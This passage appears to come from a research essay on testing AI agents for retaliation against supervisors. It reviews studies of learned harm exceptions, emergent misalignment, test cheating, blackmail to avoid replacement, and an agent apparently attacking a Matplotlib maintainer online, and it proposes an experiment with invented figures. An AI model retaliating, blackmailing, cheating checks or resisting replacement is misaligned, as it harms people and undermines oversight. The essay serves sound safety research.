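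Even if "never harm" and "never harm unless provoked" earn equal rewards, an agent isn't necessarily equally likely to learn them. "Never harm" is simpler, and a network that starts with random parameters may well learn it. But a language model has already been trained on text about many people who hurt others only when provoked. It may therefore make an exception for provocation before any harm penalty applies, and training without provocations doesn't directly discourage that exception.

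Adding a few provocations to training only partly closes the gap. A robot that loses points for injuring supervisors who stop it could still learn "never harm unless struck". A developer should therefore vary who provokes the robot, how, and how long ago. Some kinds of provocation should appear only in testing, to show whether the robot has learned a general rule against retaliation.

### How exceptions and bad habits spread

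Recent experiments show that language models can easily learn this kind of exception, although the experiments involved harmful advice or cheating rather than revenge. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model to refuse harmful requests unless they had been rewritten as maths problems. The reward penalised harmful answers to plain requests and favoured them for rewritten ones. After 60 training steps, the rate of harmful answers had risen from 8 to 82 percent for rewritten requests and had barely changed for plain ones.

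The model could therefore combine a penalty for harm with a large exception. But its reward favoured the exception, whereas training without provocations would neither reward nor penalise retaliation. The experiment doesn't show that the exception would arise from such training.

A model can also learn to harm only certain people. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models on feedback from simulated users. Half the users rewarded answers that told them what they wanted to hear, such as encouragement to start smoking to stay thin. Models learned to exploit these users more than the others.

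Larger models did this less when they played a life coach, but more when they gave advice as a general assistant. Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would learn to exploit users. If a model can treat people differently because of how they write, it could plausibly also do so because of how they have treated it, and tests with only polite users would not detect that.

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it behave worse in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that standard tests can miss it. They fine-tuned models on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing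 trip instead, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

The effect was larger with programming data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and code with security flaws. When 20 percent of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 31.2 percent of the time if its instructions asked for a format that resembled the code. Without those instructions, the rate stayed below 2.1 percent, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code.

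A test seems much more likely to reveal vengefulness if it resembles the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that models gave more malicious answers to questions that the original model represented as similar to the harmful training data. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average correlation between a question's distance from that data and the maliciousness of the answer was −0.73. The paper rejects the idea that the model acquires an evil persona, whereas the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes emergent misalignment as generalising towards malicious personas. On either view, if the training data included people taking revenge on a manager, an auditor's tests should include disputes with a manager.

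Penalties can reduce misconduct that a detector recognises. In *hacktrace* (2026), a penalty based on a good detector cut the share of passing solutions that cheated on programming tasks from 82–91 percent to 1.5 percent. With a weaker detector, models learned to evade the penalty.

### Indifference, hidden hostility and deterrence

Byrnes expects reward-maximising agents to be ruthless rather than vengeful, meaning that they don't care whether people live or die. He bases this partly on the many programs that have exploited whatever their objective allowed. One program learned to win at tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board by playing so far away that its opponent's software crashed. On this view, a robot would attack the supervisor because she was in its way, whether or not she had ever punished it. A test for grievances would find nothing even though the robot was dangerous.

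Turner's argument gives some reason for doubt, because training could lead a network to value something that accompanied its reward, such as people's safety. Byrnes replies that a mixture of goals doesn't help unless it includes real concern for people, which he thinks nobody knows how to instil through reward. He makes an exception for today's language models because he thinks they get most of their behaviour from imitating people. But imitating people also makes them more likely to copy human vengefulness.

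Other people worry that punishment hides hostility without removing it. They compare the agent to a dog that is punished for growling and learns to bite without warning. Dubiński and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure code.

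However, the misconduct in this experiment came from the insecure code, and the later training, which didn't punish anything, failed to remove all of it. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a penalty creates resentment. A penalty might hide a tendency to retaliate that a network has already learned from human text, but the worry only applies if the hostility has some such source.

Macé and colleagues want agents that can still deter uncooperative behaviour, because an agent that never punishes it may be easy to exploit. Agents should punish when it prevents harm, in their view, and not out of a desire to see the wrongdoer suffer. They admit that working out suitable punishments may be difficult.

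The main objection is that agents will misjudge people. A robot might mistake a friendly pat for an attack. If it has 500 such contacts per shift and misreads one in a thousand, it will retaliate against an innocent person every other shift on average. One compromise is to forbid the robot from ever harming people, but let it refuse requests, stop cooperating or report what happened. It would lose some power to deter, but its mistakes would do much less damage.

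### Remedies and what they may cost

Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents by their own performance instead of their rank against others. With an absolute score, an agent gains nothing just from lowering a rival's points. Relative scoring rewards choices like the one reported in *neuralFOMO* (2025), where a language model gave up four points to lower an opponent's score.

Absolute scoring doesn't help when harming a rival also raises the robot's own score, as it might when both need the same charging dock. Macé and colleagues suggest removing some competitive games from training, including those like Chicken, in which a player gains less from standing firm when the other is more likely to stand firm. But robots have to share docks, and one trained without such conflicts may handle them badly. Zero-sum training also has legitimate uses, such as debate, a proposed safety method in which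 AI systems argue against each other.

**Rewards for helping others.** A developer can add some of the other robots' points to a robot's score. This weakens its incentive to harm them, but also its incentive to resist exploitation. If the robot gets half a point for each point another robot gains, then losing 2 points to a thief who gains 2 lowers its score by only 1.

**Filtered demonstrations.** Removing examples of revenge from the data an agent imitates addresses the problem at its source, but the filter has to check how people behaved as well as whether they succeeded. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, show how little bad data is needed to cause a problem. They collected solutions to arithmetic puzzles from a stronger model and, following common practice, kept those that passed an automatic test. About 1.2 percent of these had passed by cheating.

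When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat. Several of the others learned to cheat during reinforcement learning when they first imitated the filtered solutions. One ended up cheating in over 96 percent of its solutions, although another still hardly cheated. A similar filter on workplace demonstrations would keep any act of revenge that got the job done. A stricter filter might also remove examples of people justifiably standing up for themselves, which could make the agent easier to exploit.

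Developers can deliberately provoke an agent by searching for situations that lead it into conflict, and penalise spiteful responses. This adds the cases missing from the "unless provoked" table. But developers need a way to distinguish spite from justified punishment, and Macé and colleagues say nobody has properly worked out how to do this. The agent may also learn to recognise staged provocations.

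**Explicit rules.** Khursheed and colleagues trained models on written rules, including one against causing serious harm, before rewarding them for breaking that rule. Training on the rules slowed learning, but after 120 steps the models gave harmful answers about as often as gpt-oss-20b without the rules. In 92 percent of those cases, the models reasoned that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for gpt-oss-20b. One model dismissed a homemade blade as "just a small weapon". A model might similarly reason that its rule against harm doesn't protect someone who attacked first.

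In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. They hope the model will then misbehave only when asked. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions of a similar form, and even instructions that mean the opposite, can still trigger the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts recover more of the behaviour when the model's internal representation of them is closer to that of the original instruction. Developers who train a robot with the instruction "hitting back is allowed in this exercise" should therefore also test it with "hitting back is never allowed".

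Any remedy that works could lead other agents to offer the robot worse deals, because they would no longer fear retaliation. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since other agents may not know how the developer trained the robot or may already have committed to a strategy.

When to apply a remedy depends on how goals form. If values an agent picks up early tend to persist, a developer has to prevent spite from the start, and trying to remove it later may only hide it. If the final goal depends mainly on the reward and on what networks learn most easily, the choice of reward matters more than the order of training. Macé and colleagues don't know which is closer to the truth, and they aren't confident that developers can reduce spite in an AI system whose goals have gone wrong in other ways. Testing for retaliation at several points during training, as Højmark and colleagues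 did for reward-seeking, would at least show when it appears.

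## Testing language-model agents for retaliation

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so it can act as well as write. It could carry out a convincing act of revenge even if training never rewarded it for doing so, because it has learned from human accounts of revenge.

Developers also train language models against whole categories of harm, such as deception and coercion, rather than with one harm penalty, so an auditor has no single number H to compare with the gain from retaliating. The auditor can still use the walkway calculation to find situations where an agent could gain by retaliating, but has to test a particular model to learn what it does in them.

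The agent usually has no memory of its training, so, like the warehouse robot, it can retaliate against someone for a past penalty only if it receives a record of that penalty. It learns about earlier events from its context, the text it receives before each reply, and in many experiments the researchers write that text.

### Defecting after a defection

Much of the evidence comes from repeated games. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play against each other, against simple strategies and against people. The 2023 version covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once, even though the opponent cooperated in every later round. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it cooperated from the third round on.

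GPT-4's refusal to cooperate again is consistent with a grudge and with maximizing points, since defecting scores the most against a player that cooperates whatever happens. Maximizing points doesn't by itself explain why the remark about mistakes mattered, because the opponent made the same moves with or without it. GPT-4 may have expected a player to return its cooperation after defecting by mistake but not after defecting on purpose. It may also have copied the way people excuse accidents. The game can't separate these explanations because defecting never gave GPT-4 fewer points in a round than cooperating would have.

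A game in which punishing reduces the punisher's own profit is more informative. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each choose an amount, x₁ and x₂. Raising x₁ slightly changes agent 1's profit at the rate

15 − 2x₁ − x₂

If the other agent's profit has the same form, the two agents earn the most in total when each chooses 3.75. In round 6, the researchers made the other agent choose 5.625, and agent 1 responded with 5.0. Its most profitable response was (15 − 5.625)/2, or about 4.69. Choosing 5.0 instead lowered its own profit by about 0.1 points and the other agent's by about 1.8. When the researchers made the other agent cut back to 2.5 in round 7, agent 1 returned to 3.75.

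The paper calls this tit-for-tat retaliation. However, 5.0 is also the amount each agent would choose if both maximised their own profit, so agent 1 may have defaulted to the standard solution without working out a punishment. In the final round, when punishing could no longer benefit it, the agent chose exactly its most profitable amount. That fits deterrence better than vengefulness, although a single scripted betrayal is weak evidence for either.

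*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) compared four commercial models in a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents in each pair ran on the same model. The researchers told the agents how the previous round had ended, let each apologise, and then asked for their next moves. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty points as compensation. The table shows how often an agent cooperated after the other had apologised.

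| Model | Both had defected | Only the other had defected | Only the other had defected, and it paid compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 76% | 43% of 14 cases |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 66% | 100% of 29 cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 46% | 100% of 8 cases |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50% | 21% | 3% of 30 cases |

After an apology without compensation, all four models cooperated less when only the other agent had defected than when both had. The payoffs for the next move were the same in both cases, and defecting saved an agent between 2 and 5 penalty points whatever the other did. Self-interest in that round therefore favors defecting in both cases and doesn't explain the difference. The agents seem to have responded to who had wronged whom.

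The agents' reasons for defecting are less clear. The prompt described a repeated game, so an agent might have defected to deter further defections. One Gemini agent warned its partner, "If you keep choosing OptionA, I will have to switch to OptionA." A Claude agent wrote that it had defected "to balance things out", which sounds more like revenge. But the same agent described mutual defection as cooperation, so it may have misunderstood the game.

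The figures on apologies and compensation are associations. Exploited Claude agents cooperated 76 percent of the time after an apology and 46 percent without one, but the agents chose when to apologise, so the apologies may not have caused the difference. Similarly, the compensation figures don't establish that compensation pacifies GPT-5.5 or provokes Claude. The game also doesn't let an agent accept a loss in order to hurt the other, so it can't show whether a model would give anything up for revenge.

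### Paying to punish

Experiments with costly punishment come closer to testing retaliation. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models. Groups of four played ten rounds of a contribution game like the one Nikiforakis used. In one version, a member could give up 1 point to take 3 from another.

Agents paid to punish in a median of 97 percent of runs. The option to punish tends to raise contributions among people, but here final-round contributions fell in four of the nine models with enough data to compare. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

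These agents were willing to accept a loss to hurt others, but that alone doesn't show retaliation. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested for retaliation in a similar game with six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. He compared the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlation was close to zero at every size, between −0.13 and 0.12.

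Agents at three of the model sizes punished the members who had contributed most. When people do this, they may be free riders retaliating against the cooperators who punished them. Two of the three models did it in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so their first-round punishment can't have been retaliation.

Teo concludes that the targeting isn't retaliatory, but the design gave the agents little chance to retaliate. Punishers were anonymous, and the punishment prompt in the paper lists only what each member contributed in that round, not any punishment the agent has received. One would expect a correlation near zero from such a prompt even if the model had a very strong tendency to retaliate.

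In *Outraged AI* (2025), the agent watches one player divide 30 points with another and can give up as many as 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The paper concludes that language models give emotion more weight than the points they lose when they enforce fairness. The agent isn't the victim, though, so its punishment isn't retaliation, even when it gives up most of its points.

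*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) comes closest to comparing how agents treat a wrongdoer and a bystander. Agents in two arbitrarily named groups shared points for ten rounds. Then, in a scripted history, two named members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. Afterwards, the agent could divide ten points between one of these two members and an uninvolved member of the other group, or keep points for itself. Agents running on 14 of 15 OpenAI models gave the wrongdoer about 0 points. The stronger models still gave the wrongdoers nothing after they had apologised or returned the points, or the rest of the group had reprimanded them.

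The agents lost nothing by withholding points, and their other choices look more like withdrawal than attack. On most models, they also stopped giving to members of their own group who had taken no part, and kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points. When Chen let them give up 3 of their 10 points to leave the group, at least 92 percent did so on 14 of the 15 models. A test that only lets agents attack or submit would not detect withdrawal.

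Chen also tested whether agents would give up 1 point to publicly disavow a member of their own group who had cheated. Almost every agent running on 14 of the OpenAI models did so, as did every Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, but only 12 percent of Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents and none of the Claude Opus 5.5 agents did. When the rest of the group excused the cheater, the share of agents that disavowed the cheater fell by 56 to 81 percentage points on three of the models.

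The drop fits Chen's main finding that these agents largely do what they have seen others do. During live games, GPT-6 Astra divided points equally in 590 of 592 replies. After reading a scripted history in which each group had favoured itself, it divided ten points so that its own group got 5.6 more than the other group. A model that never retaliates among polite agents might do so after reading about agents that retaliate.

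### Harm without an earlier punishment

Some of the best-known safety tests create situations where a model can keep a goal only by harming someone. In one example, a model blackmails an executive to stop him from replacing it. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied such choices in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They first had the model compare pairs of goals and pairs of harms, then used these comparisons to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity.

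These scores predicted what the model did when a goal and a harm conflicted. The model was more likely to choose the harmful act when the goal was more important and less likely when the harm was more severe, and the two effects added up. Together they explained over half of the variation in cases that Jaipersaud and Creager had left out of the fit.

None of this is evidence of retaliation, because nobody in the scenarios had punished the model. The executive is an obstacle to the model's goal whether or not he has done anything to the model, just as pressing the button in the toy interruption experiments was useful to the agent before any interruption. A test for retaliation would have to keep the goal and the harm the same and vary only what the executive had previously done to the model.

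Their method is still useful for such a test. They split the rate of harmful acts into two parts:

share of harmful runs = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

A harm rate of 10 percent could mean that the model reaches a decision in every run and chooses harm in a tenth of them, or that it reaches a decision in only a fifth of runs and chooses harm in half of those. In the simulated mailbox, where the model had to find the relevant facts by reading emails, low rates were mostly due to runs in which it never reached a decision. An auditor who mistook those runs for refusals would overestimate the model's safety.

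Hostile replies to abusive users may not be retaliation, although they look more like it because the user was hostile first. A model that has learned from online arguments may return an insult because such exchanges usually continue that way. It may also be trying to make the user stop, which would be deterrence. The model doesn't lose any points for insulting someone, either. A distressed reply isn't retaliation unless it harms the user.

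One control is to let a polite second user take over the same conversation. If the model stays just as hostile, its hostility isn't aimed at the person who insulted it. Another control is to show the model equally abusive messages that the user wrote to somebody else.

Training on unrelated data could also make a model hostile by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automatic search for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, such as making it resist shutdown. They found 6,575 such datasets. When machine learning researchers read the data and tried to identify a behaviour it caused, they were right in only 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

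Ye and colleagues also mention a real case, in which training data about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. An auditor therefore can't rule out hostile behaviour by checking that the training data contains no revenge, and finding hostile behaviour doesn't show that the model has a grievance.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent appeared to retaliate against Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had closed a code contribution from an account called MJ Rathbun because the project requires contributions to come from people. According to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. "Judge the code, not the coder," it wrote. "Your prejudice is hurting Matplotlib."

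The post was called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, it claimed that Shambaugh had rejected the code because he felt threatened and wanted to protect his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh said that the post used his past contributions and personal information from the internet, and presented invented details as fact.

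He and other developers objected, and on Wednesday the account posted an apology admitting it had broken the project's code of conduct. Someone removed the attack from the blog, but The Register couldn't establish who. According to Shambaugh, the account kept submitting code to other projects.

The agent appears to have run on OpenClaw, a platform that people use to let agents act on their computers and the internet with little oversight. A file called SOUL.md defines each OpenClaw agent's personality. Shambaugh suspected that either the owner or the agent itself had added an instruction to this file to focus on open source software. If the file also contained an instruction never to back down from an argument, the agent might have been following that instruction when it attacked, rather than retaliating.

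It is also unclear who wrote the posts. Shambaugh was convinced that the agent had acted on its own, and The Decoder called it unlikely that a person had directly ordered the attack. The Register was more cautious, pointing out that the owner might have written the attack, or had an AI tool write it, and made it look like the agent's work. It said it was just as unclear who had written the apology. When it published its report, the owner was still unknown, and nobody had replied from the email address linked to the account.

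If a person wrote the attack, the case isn't evidence about how agents behave. If the agent wrote it because of the rejection, the attack was retaliation in the sense used here, since it harmed the person who had imposed the loss. The motive would still be unclear. Shambaugh thought the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code, which would mean it expected a later benefit. The agent may just as plausibly have been imitating the many angry posts developers have published about gatekeeping. The quick apology is only weak evidence against vengefulness, because nobody knows who wrote it.

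Someone with the agent's files could investigate further by rerunning the agent on a copy of the website. In some runs, an automatic rule, rather than a person, could close the contribution. In others, the maintainer could leave the project after closing it, so that shaming him would gain the agent nothing.

### A test that separates the explanations

The same idea works for a language-model agent that plans deliveries in the warehouse. Suppose it starts each run with 10 credits and its instructions are to keep as many as possible. It then loses 4 of them, either because the supervisor cancels its plan or because a power fault deletes the plan. After that, it can file a false complaint against one person, which uses up 2 of the agent's credits and takes 6 from that person.

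The agent can complain about the supervisor in half of the runs and only about a bystander in the other half. The bystander has no power over the agent and played no part in the loss. The tester also varies whether harming the supervisor can help the agent later. In some runs, ten more rounds follow, and a complaint suspends the supervisor for a few rounds and makes her more cautious when she returns. In others, the tester tells the agent that this is its last action and that nobody will connect it with the complaint. Complaining about the bystander never helps the agent.

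The table gives invented rates for four imaginary agents, each with a single motive. All of them complain 4 percent of the time for no particular reason.

| What caused the loss, and whom the agent can harm | Can harm help later? | Deterrence | Obstruction | Vengefulness | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor caused it, supervisor is the target | Yes | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Supervisor caused it, supervisor is the target | No | 4% | 4% | 60% | 60% |
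| Same, but nothing resembles a human quarrel | No | 4% | 4% | 60% | 10% |
| Power fault caused it, supervisor is the target | Yes | 4% | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| Power fault caused it, supervisor is the target | No | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Supervisor caused it, bystander is the target | Never | 4% | 4% | 4% | 15% |
| Power fault caused it, bystander is the target | Never | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Obstruction here means disabling the punisher, which benefits the agent even after a power fault because the supervisor could still cancel plans in later rounds. The imitating agent behaves much like the vengeful one until the tester rewrites the scenario in neutral terms, with account numbers instead of people and "entry reversed" instead of "plan cancelled". The imitating agent also sometimes responds to the loss by harming a bystander, as people do.

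A real model will probably mix these motives. Suppose the tester finds the following rates for complaints about the supervisor, which are again invented.

| | Harm can help later | Harm can't help later |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor caused the loss | 48% | 20% |
| Power fault caused the loss | 18% | 4% |

After a power fault, the possibility of a later benefit raises the rate from 4 to 18 percent, so obstruction accounts for about 14 points. When no benefit is possible, the supervisor's cancellation raises the rate from 4 to 20 percent, so vengefulness and imitation together account for about 16 points. If these effects simply added, the rate would be 34 percent when the agent was punished earlier and could benefit later. The actual rate is 48 percent, and the extra 14 points appear only when both conditions hold, as one would expect from deterrence.

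Suppose that in the neutral version, when no benefit is possible, the rate is 7 percent after a cancellation and still 4 percent after a power fault. The gap has shrunk from 16 points to 3, so most of it depended on the resemblance to a human quarrel. With 200 runs of each kind, the margin of error is about 6 points for the 16-point gap and between 4 and 5 points for the 3-point gap, so the smaller gap could be chance. The deterrence estimate combines four rates and has a margin of about 11 points. Detecting a small amount of vengefulness would take a thousand or more runs of each kind.

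The agent could also learn from the cancellation that the supervisor is strict, which could raise the rate by making obstruction look like deterrence. To prevent this, the tester can tell the agent in every run how often she cancels other agents' plans. The tester can also let the agent request a different supervisor without penalty. An agent whose only goal is to escape her power should make that request, and so might one whose goal is to withdraw, like many agents in Chen's experiment.

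Some models may not adjust their behavior when a run is ending. Teo's agents contributed less in games with a fixed length than in games without one, but they didn't cut their contributions when the prompt announced the final round. Bin Tareaf found the opposite problem in three of ten models, which defected in the last round even when the payoffs gave them no reason to. A model that ignores the ending might complain in the last round because it habitually complains to deter harm, and the test would wrongly count it as vengeful. The tester should therefore include a harmless choice whose best answer changes in the last round, and exclude models that don't respond to the change.

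Models may also misjudge what they gain or lose by an act. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, an agent could accept a share of 100 points or reject it, and in one version rejecting earned it a guaranteed 40. One model still accepted offers of 10 in that version. Others rejected nearly every offer in the ordinary version, where rejecting earned nothing. Those rejections could be spite, or they could equally be a failure to respond to the payoffs.

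Small details of the prompt can also have large effects. Reversing the order of two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, so the test should randomise the order of the options. The 2-credit charge matters too. In Chen's experiment, a group label alone often produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism when giving was free, but only about 2 when agents could keep the points for themselves.

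The tester should count what agents do and not rely on what they say. On some of Chen's models, agents whose group was being attacked by another never said they would leave, but many paid to leave when they could. The tester could also add runs in which the agent first reads about other agents that complained after a cancellation, since a model that conforms to its group may retaliate only then.

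These tests measure how an agent responds to a punishment within the run. The agent doesn't remember penalties from training, so to test whether it would retaliate for one, the tester has to put a record of the penalty in the context. One version of the context could include a training log in which the supervisor entered a large penalty against the model, and another could say that an automatic program entered it. If the agent complains about the supervisor more often in the first version, even when complaining can't help it, then a record of past penalties is enough to make the agent target her. A developer might then keep the names of trainers and reviewers out of any files the agent can read.
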